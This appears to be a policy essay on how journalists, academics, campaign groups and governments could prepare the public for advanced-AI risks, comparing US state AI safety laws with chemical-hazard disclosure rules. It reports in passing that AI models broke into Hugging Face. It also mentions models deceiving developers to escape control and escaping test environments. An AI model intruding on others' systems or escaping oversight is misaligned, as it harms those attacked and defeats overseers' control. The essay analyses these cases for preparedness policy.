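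AI companies put money into journalism too. In September 2026, OpenAI announced more than 400 free ChatGPT subscriptions for students and staff at two leading American journalism schools (OpenAI, 2026). It has also supported an accelerator programme that has served over 165 newsrooms. The Lenfest Institute says that OpenAI and Microsoft together provided $10m, half of it in software credits, for a programme it runs to help newsrooms hire AI engineers. These projects mostly help newsrooms to use AI, and none requires favourable coverage of it. But an editor who depends on a company's credits may hesitate to publish an investigation that is hostile to that company.

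Licensing deals, in which an AI company pays to use a publisher's articles, create a similar conflict of interest. The Pulitzer Center points out that OpenAI signs such deals while many publishers accuse AI companies of misusing their copyrighted work. Hostile coverage could lose money for a publisher that has signed a deal, but may benefit one that is suing. Some newsrooms face pressure from both directions. The Verge, for example, has taken Tarbell fellows, and its parent company, Vox Media, signed a licensing deal with OpenAI in 2024. Readers can allow for these interests only if the news outlet discloses them when it first publishes the article, which NBC did not do.

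The deals may also affect where people get their news in an emergency. IPPR's *ChatGPT draws more on GB News, Al Jazeera, and Marie Claire* (2026) found that popular AI tools drew on a narrow and inconsistent range of outlets and often sidelined trusted British journalism such as the BBC's. The think tank blamed unclear rules, under which AI companies pay some publishers, use others' work for free and leave out those that block access. Someone who asks a chatbot whether the city's hospital has closed may get an answer shaped by a commercial contract.

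Low public trust also limits what journalists can do. Only 28% of Americans had much confidence in the news media in 2025, the lowest share Gallup had recorded. People who distrust national newspapers may still believe a local radio station about which pharmacies are open, but local stations rarely have a reporter who can read a 91-page analysis of an AI incident. A national reporter could read the analysis and share a plain summary with hundreds of local newsrooms.

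### What academics can measure

Academics can bring scattered evidence together and say how far experts agree about it. The most prominent attempt is the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by an international group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Reviewers from industry and civil-society groups in several parts of the world commented on it. It includes a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of Bengio, any individual contributor or the governments that supported it.

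The disclaimer lets a government support the AI report without endorsing every sentence, so although it sounds evasive, it means the writers need not remove a finding because a minister dislikes it. By contrast, governments approve the main summaries of United Nations climate reports line by line, which gives the text authority but lets any country haggle over the wording.

The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) is about what safety researchers should work on. The participants included employees of Google DeepMind and Anthropic, a Chinese government research academy and the Future of Life Institute. If people with such different interests agree on something, outsiders have good reason to take it seriously. But a text they could all accept may leave out the disputes the public most needs to hear about.

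Neither document is meant for households. A journalist could use the safety report to check whether a company's claim is within the range of expert opinion, and an emergency planner could turn parts of it into advice. Someone has to adapt this material for the public, but universities rarely reward academics for doing so.

Academics could do more by measuring preparedness. Suppose a researcher sends the warning with the medicines list by letter to a random half of a group of households, and nothing to the rest. A month later, interviewers ask to see the list. If 10% of households would have one anyway and the letter raises that to 14%, she would need about 1,000 households in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. At $50 each, the interviews would cost about $100,000, roughly half the average grant from OpenAI's People-First AI Fund. The failed tobacco experiment shows why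 she should send the letter directly rather than buy extra advertising that people may not notice.

This work doesn't require access to a frontier model, which a university can't afford to train. A university can run a survey to measure a campaign's effect and publish the result even if the campaign had no effect.

Teaching is a slower route. A lecturer can show students how to read a system card or why a confident chatbot may be wrong, and some of those students will become teachers, nurses and journalists whom other people ask about AI. But most adults will never take a course on AI. They learn about it from the news and social media, so academics also have to reach them through journalists. The Reuters Institute's *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?* found that academics made up about 17% of sources in the British coverage.

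### What academics cannot see

Academics usually do well in trust polls, but the public may overestimate how much academics know about the newest models. University researchers can usually test a model only after its release. METR and Redwood Research could examine the Hugging Face break-in closely because OpenAI gave them access, but companies can refuse such access.

A researcher who tries to make even a released model misbehave may break the company's terms of use and lose her account. In March 2024, more than a hundred researchers signed an open letter asking AI companies to protect people who test their models in good faith. Promising this protection would place little burden on a developer, and it would let outsiders find some dangers before criminals do.

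Academic publishing is slow as well. The study by Zai and colleagues appeared two and a half years after the last of the articles it analysed. That delay matters little for a theory of how the media work, but it would make a warning about a particular model useless, because customers would have moved on to several newer ones.

Industry funding is another problem. A 2021 study by Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla compared large technology companies to the tobacco industry. Of the computer scientists they studied at four leading universities, more than half of those whose funding could be traced had received money from these technology companies. Researchers who hope for another grant may avoid questions that could upset the funder. A grant does not make a finding false, though, and few other funders can pay for the computing power that AI research needs. Universities could publish each academic's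 industry funding and consulting work in one place, so that reporters can check it before quoting that academic.

The hardest limit on this work is disagreement among experts, which neither money nor access will quickly remove. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, between 38% and 51%, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction. An academic who tells the public either that "experts say" AI may destroy humanity or that experts dismiss the idea is leaving out about half of them. She can instead report the split and add that researchers on both sides would probably advise a hospital to keep paper backups.

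### Campaign groups and their reach

Civil-society groups can make demands, which most academics and journalists avoid. Their campaigns can also repeat the same message for years, while a newspaper moves on to other stories after a week.

Journalists, academics and civil-society groups can publish scorecards of AI developers, such as the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index. They could also grade developers on how well they inform the public. For each incident, they could record how many days passed before the public heard about it, whether the company explained it in plain language, and whether the explanation told people what to do. They would need only published documents, so companies could not block the work by refusing to cooperate.

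Other groups go directly to politicians. *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community* (Alfour, 2026) describes how ControlAI, a group that campaigns on extinction risk, reaches the public through advertisements and politicians through unsolicited emails, then explains the risk to them. In little more than a year it briefed over 150 British lawmakers, and 112 supported its campaign for binding regulation. These are ControlAI's own figures, and a lawmaker who supports a campaign may not vote for a costly law. Still, the figures are evidence against the common advice that politicians will listen only to talk of present harms.

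Few people do this work. *The bottleneck is political will, not research* estimates that US AI safety has about 3.6 researchers for every advocate, and argues that the field gives more status to research than to advocacy. The ratio suggests that the lack of public engagement is partly the field's own choice, though it doesn't show that more advocates would achieve more.

Films and videos can reach far more people than meetings. *Blackfish*, a 2013 documentary about captive killer whales, turned many viewers against the SeaWorld parks, and in 2016 the company announced that it would stop breeding the animals. People who saw the film knew they could respond by not buying a ticket. It is harder for a film about AI to give viewers something useful to do, because they can't easily avoid AI and would gain little protection by doing so. A YouTube video based on *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI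 escapes human control, has millions of views, and Vice President JD Vance said he had read the written version, but neither fact shows that anyone is better prepared.

The number of views a video gets is a poor guide to its value for money. Suppose a video costs $100,000 and two million people watch it, which works out at five cents per viewer. If one viewer in 200 then writes down the family's medicines, the video has prepared 10,000 households at $10 each. If only one in 20,000 does, it has prepared 100 households at $1,000 each. Producers know how many people watched but seldom find out what those viewers did afterwards.

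Public deliberation reaches very few people but gives them much more influence over the result. Organisers recruit a small group that resembles the wider population, let it question experts who disagree, and ask it for recommendations. In 2020 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, did this with 50 people, who discussed biometric technology such as facial recognition. A similar panel could consider how much risk society should accept from AI agents, which is a question about values. However, no government or company has to follow the panel's advice, and people who don't take part learn only what the media report.

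### Donors and aims of their own

Campaign groups and their donors want particular outcomes. The Future of Life Institute, for example, favours slower AI development. Tani reports that Coefficient Giving supports work on catastrophic risks and has ties to Anthropic. He adds that a group Coefficient Giving effectively created paid for AI fellows in US Senate offices. Critics see a network in which the same donors support the researchers, the lobbyists and the reporters who cover both. The donors reply that their views are widely shared and that they do not interfere in editorial decisions.

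The "truth" campaign also had an aim, but it was uncontroversial because almost everyone wanted fewer teenagers to smoke. Slowing AI development is much more controversial. A group that campaigns for it can still give accurate advice on fraud, but its opponents may ignore that advice. Household advice would be better left to organisations without a position on superintelligence. AARP, which represents older Americans, already runs a free fraud helpline. It has no special knowledge of AI, but the people most at risk know its name, and a developer could send it a short email about new kinds of voice-cloning fraud.

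A related criticism comes from inside the AI safety movement. *The AI safety movement needs normies*, published in *Transformer*, a Tarbell project, argues that a technical community concerned with extinction raised the alarm before building a broad coalition that could have turned people's anxiety and anger into political action.

Others have begun to build such a coalition. About 90 political, community and thought leaders met privately in New Orleans in January 2026 to work on a declaration about AI, according to HumanXAI (2026). The organisers deliberately left out the large AI companies. The teachers' union and a body of the AFL-CIO, the main US union federation, endorsed the text alongside Christian and interfaith groups. Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, a former adviser to Democratic presidents, both signed it. A union member or churchgoer who would never read an AI newsletter may well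 listen to her own organisation. The coalition still has ties to the industry, because Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic pay for a centre where the same teachers' union trains its members.

### A society for public preparedness

In the 2026 Effective Altruism Forum post *We should have focused on AI risk communication for public*, a writer announced the AI Risk Communication for Public Preparedness Society, a group whose main job would be preparing the public. The founder had spent months raising the subject on social media and a personal website, with little effect. They compare the group's ambition to that of METR and Redwood Research, and invite journalists and communications professionals to join.

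At that point the society was mostly a plan. The founder gave no budget and intended to spend the following weeks working out how to start it and looking for collaborators and advisers. The post sensibly argues that policies are more likely to succeed if their intended beneficiaries understand the risks and feel able to act. But it offers no evidence that a new organisation would build that understanding and confidence better than an emergency-planning office or a bank.

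The society could test that cheaply by writing two one-page versions of one incident report, one for hospital managers and one for families, and running the kind of household trial described above. If the letter worked better with a local hospital's name on it than with the society's, the society should write the advice and let hospitals send it.

The non-profit would also have to choose its funders carefully. Its founder announced it to effective altruists because they were the largest group of like-minded people within reach, but critics already distrust that community's influence on AI policy and journalism. Money from developers would raise the same suspicion that surrounded Philip Morris. The "truth" campaign could use tobacco companies' money without being controlled by them because 46 states had sued the companies and made them pay, but a small non-profit can't force AI developers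 to do the same.

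## What governments can do

Governments can require AI developers to do things that journalists and charities can only request. A law that binds every developer also prevents rivals from winning customers by keeping quiet, which is the obstacle that stopped the lone developer in the hypothetical $50m campaign. Governments also run the emergency services and can write to every household, including those that never follow the news. So far, though, they have used their power over developers mainly to get information for themselves.

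### Laws that make developers report

Three US states have passed laws aimed at frontier developers. California passed the first, SB 53, in September 2025. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. According to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026), the Illinois law closely follows the definitions and thresholds of the other two. All three apply to developers whose models took more than 10^26 calculations to train, and put most duties on those with annual revenue above $500m. How California carries out its law therefore matters well beyond the state, and *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) extends this point to other countries.

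The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, covers many kinds of AI. Its strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those that pose "systemic risk", and a voluntary Code of Practice sets out how their developers can comply. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025.

| Law | Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Who receives the report | What the developer must publish | Protection for staff who speak up |
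|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services | Safety framework, and a report with each new model | Yes, mainly for safety staff |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services | The same as in California | None in the act |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 72 hours | Emergency-management agency and attorney general | The same, plus a redacted yearly audit | Yes |
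| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | The EU's AI Office and national authorities | Summary of training data; under the code, summaries of safety documents where needed | Yes, under a general EU directive |

If an incident could soon kill or seriously injure someone, the three states give the developer only 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the 72-hour limit considerably shorter than California's 15 days. But the 72 hours start only when the developer has good reason to believe an incident has happened, which again favours companies that monitor their models badly.

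The laws would give little early warning about a new model. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires developers to publish a report when they release a model, and customers can start using the model the same day. For models they use only internally, developers send summaries of their risk assessments to the Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months, and the office keeps them confidential. Peter Wildeford argues in Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* that the public deserves to hear about a new capability closer to when a company notices it, so that people have longer to prepare. He also argues that biosecurity experts and officials need to know immediately if a model can explain new ways to make biological weapons.

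### What the laws miss

SB 53 was in force when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face but did not cover the break-in, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called the gap a mistake. Much of it comes from the law's definition of a "critical safety incident". Most of the definition's categories require a death, an injury, or harm on the scale of a catastrophe, defined as more than 50 people dead or seriously hurt or more than $1bn in damage. The one exception is a model that deceives its developer to escape control, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

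New York and Illinois copied this definition. The European code comes closer to covering the break-in because its list of serious incidents includes cybersecurity breaches in which nobody is hurt.

OpenAI asked California for a stronger AI safety law in August, although it had opposed state legislation on AI safety in 2024. It wanted the state to make developers monitor models during training and testing for attempts to get past another organisation's security, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. Monitoring would help developers notice such incidents, but the law would need a separate duty to make them tell the public.

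Even when an incident meets the definition, the public may not hear about it for a long time. All three states exempt incident reports from public-records requests. California's Office of Emergency Services must write an anonymised, aggregated summary each year from January 2027. New York's office starts in 2028. Illinois starts in 2029, according to the engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which preceded the signed law.

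Suppose a model's attack on a hospital injures several patients in California on 4 January 2027, just after the first summary appears, and the developer discovers the model's role the same day. The developer has until 19 January to file its full report. Someone may choose to disclose the attack sooner, but the law doesn't guarantee the public any information until January 2028, when the case will be included in a total that doesn't name the company. With earlier warning, a bank in another city could have spent that year fixing its own systems.

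New York could require AI developers to tell the public more without passing another law. Its new office can write rules that require developers to publish more, including information after a critical safety incident, according to a summary by the law firm Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The office could require a one-page account in plain language within 30 days of an incident, with a sentence on what, if anything, people should do. US air-crash investigators usually publish their first findings in about the same time.

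The state laws do restrict false reassurance. A developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models, unless it spoke in good faith and had reasonable grounds. A company would be breaking the law if it called a model safe while its own tests suggested the opposite, but not if it simply left the risks out of its advertising.

The penalties are small for companies of this size. California can fine a developer up to $1m per violation, which is about 16 minutes of Anthropic's revenue at $90m a day. New York can charge up to $3m for repeated violations. The EU can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15m, whichever is higher, so the maximum for a company with annual revenue of $30bn would be $900m.

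Illinois also requires an outside audit every year. Neither the auditor nor the developer may hold a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay may not depend on the result. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. The developer still chooses and pays the auditor, so the requirement only partly answers Karpf's objection that evaluators sit at a desk the company provides. But a developer that dislikes the findings cannot simply withdraw, as it could from a voluntary audit.

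### Protecting people who speak up

In the 2024 open letter, employees asked for a safe way to report dangers to regulators, and SB 53 gives some employees one. A developer may not punish a "covered employee" for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable manager about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who reports through it. If an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

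SB 53's whistleblower protection covers only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who sees an alarming test result may not qualify, though California's general whistleblower law protects workers who report breaches of the law. SB 53 does not protect any employee for telling a newspaper. Reports to the attorney general are exempt from public-records requests, and the attorney general must publish only an anonymised yearly summary. Jacob Coxon, who took his fears about Anthropic straight to the public, would probably have gained little from this protection.

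MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that New York's lawmakers dropped whistleblower protection and outside audits from the final act. Illinois kept both, according to Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen’s landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*.

EU law goes furthest in protecting workers who warn the public. Under the 2019 Whistleblower Directive, a worker who goes to the press keeps her protection if she first reported to the authorities and they did not act in time, or if she reasonably believes the danger to the public is imminent. An American state could copy that rule, though journalists would still have to judge whether the worker was right.

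### Whether disclosure changes what companies do

One good reason to make companies disclose a danger is that they may then reduce it. The clearest result comes from a British climate rule that made listed companies put their greenhouse-gas emissions in their annual reports. *Unmitigated?* cites a 2021 study by Downar and colleagues, who found that those companies then cut emissions by about 8% relative to European peers.

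Suppose emissions at the European companies fell from 100 to 95 over the same years for reasons that affected both groups, such as energy prices. An 8% difference would put the British companies at about 87. Comparing the two groups removes the effect of causes they share, but something else that changed only in Britain could still have caused the difference.

Some of this should carry over to AI. A chief executive who must publish how many times her models escaped a test environment will want next year's number to be lower. But she can lower it either by containing the models better or by looking less hard for escapes. A tonne of carbon dioxide is the same at every company, whereas each AI developer decides which tests to run and what counts as an escape. An AI disclosure law would need common definitions, and someone to check the figures, before they could work as emissions figures do.

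The study also measured what companies did rather than how prepared ordinary people were. *Unmitigated?* describes the EU AI Act's disclosure duties as notices to people using an AI system and technical documents for regulators. A patient whose hospital is under attack by someone using AI is not a user of the attacker's system, so she receives neither the notices nor the documents.

### Warning the neighbours

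Chemical-safety law offers governments a model for preparing the public for advanced-AI risks. In July 1976, an accident at a factory near Seveso, in northern Italy, released a cloud of dioxin over nearby towns. The EU's law on sites with dangerous substances is named after the town. For the sites with the largest quantities, Article 14 of the current version, the Seveso III Directive of 2012, requires governments to make sure that everyone a major accident could affect receives clear information about what to do, without having to ask for it. Schools and hospitals must receive it too, and it must be sent at least every five years.

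An annex to the directive lists the contents, which include what the site does, which substances it holds and how they could hurt people, how the public will hear of an accident, what to do if one happens, and where to find out more.

After a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in December 1984, the United States passed the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act of 1986. The law requires companies to tell state officials, local planners and the fire department which hazardous chemicals they store, and to report dangerous releases immediately. Local emergency planning committees use the information to write a plan that residents may inspect. The committees must include firefighters, hospital staff, journalists, community groups and people from the plants.

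The US Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act of 1986 gives information about hazardous chemicals to local planners who know which roads flood and which nursing home cannot evacuate quickly. Residents mostly have to look for this information themselves, and many never do. The act also created a public register of toxic releases. Reported releases fell considerably over the following decade, although companies often estimated the figures themselves.

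Here is how the main items on Seveso's list might look in two invented notices, one from a chlorine plant and one from a frontier developer:

| Item | Chlorine plant | Frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Chlorine could leak from our tanks. It burns the eyes and lungs. | Criminals could use our model to attack hospitals and banks. Records and card payments could fail for several days. |
| Warning signal | A siren that rises and falls for one minute. | An alert from your city, once officials know about the attack. |
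| What to do | Go indoors, shut the windows and turn on local radio. | Use the cash and medicines list you keep at home. Call your bank only on the number on your card. |
| Where to learn more | The fire service, or our open day in May. | Your city's emergency office, or our published test results. |

An AI developer would find it harder than a chemical plant to decide where to send a notice about its risks. If a plant's chlorine could drift two kilometres, the people at risk live in a circle of about 12.6 square kilometres. At 2,000 people per square kilometre, that is about 25,000 people, and the plant can post a leaflet to each of them. People who live near the developer's data centres, however, are in no more danger from a cyberattack than anyone else. The victims could be in any city where a hospital runs software with the flaw being exploited.

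The US government could mail a notice to every household. At 50 cents each, notices to about 130 million households would cost $65m, or $13m each if five developers split the cost. That is affordable, but if each developer sent its own leaflet, people would get five nearly identical ones, and nobody could predict which company's model would be involved in the next attack.

An AI-enabled attack is also harder to warn people about than a chemical leak. The operator of a chlorine plant can see the pressure drop in the tank and sound the siren, but an AI developer may not know that an attack is under way, and the hospital may not know for weeks that AI was involved. A safety leaflet about a developer that releases a new model every four to six weeks could also be wrong within months, whereas one about a chlorine plant stays accurate for five years.

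Public warnings about AI would work better if they went through the institutions that could be attacked, such as hospitals, because these have fixed locations. Governments could require developers to send emergency planners and cybersecurity agencies a short hazard sheet whenever a new model makes some kind of attack much easier. The planners and agencies could pass it to hospitals and banks, which would tell their patients and customers what to expect. This is closer to the US Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act, under which companies report chemical hazards to local emergency planners, than to the EU's Seveso Directive, under which people living near hazardous sites are told about the risks. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) also recommends sending different kinds of information to different agencies, such as information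 about biological risks to biosecurity agencies.

For loss of control, the third row of the notice would have to stay empty, but governments could still borrow from chemical law. Article 15 of Seveso III gives people an early chance to comment on plans for a new site or a major change to an existing one. Consulting the public about every new AI model would be impractical, but a government could consult people about a standing rule, such as which dangerous abilities should stop a developer from releasing a model.

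### Writing to every household

A government can help people prepare for AI-related emergencies without knowing which company will cause them. In November 2024 Sweden's civil-contingencies agency began sending a 32-page brochure, *In case of crisis or war*, to more than five million households. It advises people to keep water, food and some cash at home, explains the national warning system and tells readers to check where information comes from. The brochure is mainly about war and extreme weather, but a family that followed it would cope much better if an AI-enabled attack stopped card payments.

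An agency could test whether people act on a brochure by running a household trial like the one for the medicines letter. Printing and delivering five million copies takes time anyway, so the agency would only have to choose at random which towns get theirs first.

Governments can also test models themselves. The UK AI Security Institute examines some frontier models before their release and publishes some of its findings. In its December 2025 trends report, it found that models could complete about half of its apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks, up from about a tenth in early 2024. A hospital manager could use that comparison, which comes from an organization that doesn't sell models. But the institute relies on voluntary access, so developers can decide what it sees and when. It also has a possible conflict of interest, because it is part of a government that wants AI companies to invest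 in Britain.

AI literacy policies do less to prepare the public than their name suggests. Article 4 of the EU AI Act, which began to apply in February 2025, required companies that build or use AI systems to give their staff enough knowledge to handle them. In November 2025, the European Commission put forward its Omnibus proposal to simplify the act, which would have replaced this requirement with a duty on the Commission and national governments to encourage such training. Companies would have faced less legal pressure to provide it.

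Neither wording covers most of the people at risk. The act's definition of AI literacy includes the knowledge of people affected by AI systems, but Article 4 concerns staff and others who operate the systems for a company. It could lead a hospital to teach a clerk not to paste patient records into a chatbot, but it would not lead anyone to tell patients what happens when those records disappear. Schools do more for the wider public when they teach children to question pictures and messages, as Finland's do.

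### Who speaks in an emergency

In two of the three states, incident reports go to the agencies that already plan for disasters. California's Office of Emergency Services deals with earthquakes and wildfires, and its Illinois counterpart with tornadoes and floods. These agencies know how to write a warning and which local officials to call. SB 53 lets the California office pass an incident report to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or other state agencies. The office must first weigh trade secrets and security, and the law does not require it to warn hospitals or residents.

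In the attack on the city hospital, the hospital should say which departments are open, and the city should say where else to go. Banks should tell customers that their money is safe, if it is, and when cards may work again. The national cybersecurity agency should tell other organisations which software to disconnect. The developer may know something the others don't, such as whether the attackers still have access to its model. It should tell the cybersecurity agency first, because a company that speaks alone during an attack has obvious reasons to play down its part.

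Someone also has to decide who speaks to the public first when facts are missing. In Britain, the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 partly settles this by requiring councils, emergency services and health bodies to keep arrangements for warning and advising the public in an emergency, whatever its cause. They could therefore warn people about a hospital outage without first establishing that it was an "AI incident". But they would still need the technical facts, and a council is unlikely to have anyone who could question a developer's account.

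Governments have begun to rehearse for AI incidents, but mostly with specialists. In June 2024 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) ran the federal government's first tabletop exercise on an AI security incident, in which more than 50 experts from agencies and companies talked through a scenario. It held another that September and published a playbook in January 2025. The playbook explains how companies and agencies can voluntarily share information, but not what a city should tell people who cannot buy food during an incident.

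A local exercise could test whether a public warning works. The city, the hospital, a bank and a developer would have two hours to agree on one message. Ten residents who had not heard the discussion would then receive the message and say what they would do. If half of them would call the number in a fraudulent text, the message needs rewriting. The exercise would also show whether the city can reach the developer by phone.

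An escaped model spreading through computer networks would be much harder to plan for. Officials might have to tell people to distrust messages that appeared to come from the officials themselves. They would need a channel that an attacker could not easily imitate, such as broadcast radio, and people would have to know about it beforehand. Sweden's warning system already uses radio and television as well as sirens.

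### Objections to relying on governments

Governments also have reasons not to publicize AI's risks. They want AI for their armed forces and economies, and they compete with other countries to get it. The three state laws define catastrophic risk to exclude risks from lawful federal government activity, so a developer would not have to assess the dangers of a legal military use for its public report.

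Some officials also reject the warnings outright, as President Trump did in September. In February 2026 the White House told Utah's Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to a Republican bill on AI transparency. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill would have required public safety plans and incident reports within 15 days, and given whistleblowers a right to sue. It passed a House committee without dissent but died in the state Senate.

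Other parts of government can act when one part refuses. A December 2025 executive order set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws, but Illinois still passed its law. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law in 2026 over a technology trade group's objections, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Doug Fiefia, who wrote the Utah bill, beat a sitting state senator in the Republican primary by 69.5% to 30.5% despite the White House's opposition to the bill, though voters may have had other reasons to choose him.

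Congress could still override some of these state rules. The FRONTIER Act, which members of both parties introduced in the House in July, would originally have stopped states from adding duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. In November its Democratic co-sponsor, Lori Trahan, outlined a change that would let more protective state laws survive, but she has not released the full text. This would be a large change, because the original wording could have replaced the state rules in the table above with whatever a future Congress was willing to keep.

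Democrats won both houses of the US Congress in November 2026, and more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, think the states may still move faster than Congress, since Democrats gained full control of six more of them. The promises they describe are mostly about data centres, surveillance and investigations of technology companies, and none is about preparing households.

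Detailed disclosures could also help attackers. To limit this risk, Kolt and colleagues, some of whom worked at Google DeepMind, propose giving different readers different amounts of detail. Only governments would learn how developers train their models. Governments, other developers and trusted outside experts would see test results, incidents and near misses, but a developer would see these only if it shared its own.

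This is a sensible way to handle dangerous details, but it leaves out the public, who could safely receive a general account without the technical details. SB 53 already lets developers black out material for security reasons if they describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the original for five years. Confidential reports also create a risk, since an agency that collects every developer's worst test results becomes an attractive target for spies.

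Many people would not believe an official warning about AI, given that most Americans doubt the government can regulate it well. But people who distrust national politicians may still trust the fire service or the local hospital, so the government can issue warnings in those organizations' names. It helps if the same office has already sent useful advice about floods, because people can then judge it by experience. A government that first warns about AI during an attack, after years of calling the danger exaggerated, will find it much harder to get people to follow its instructions.
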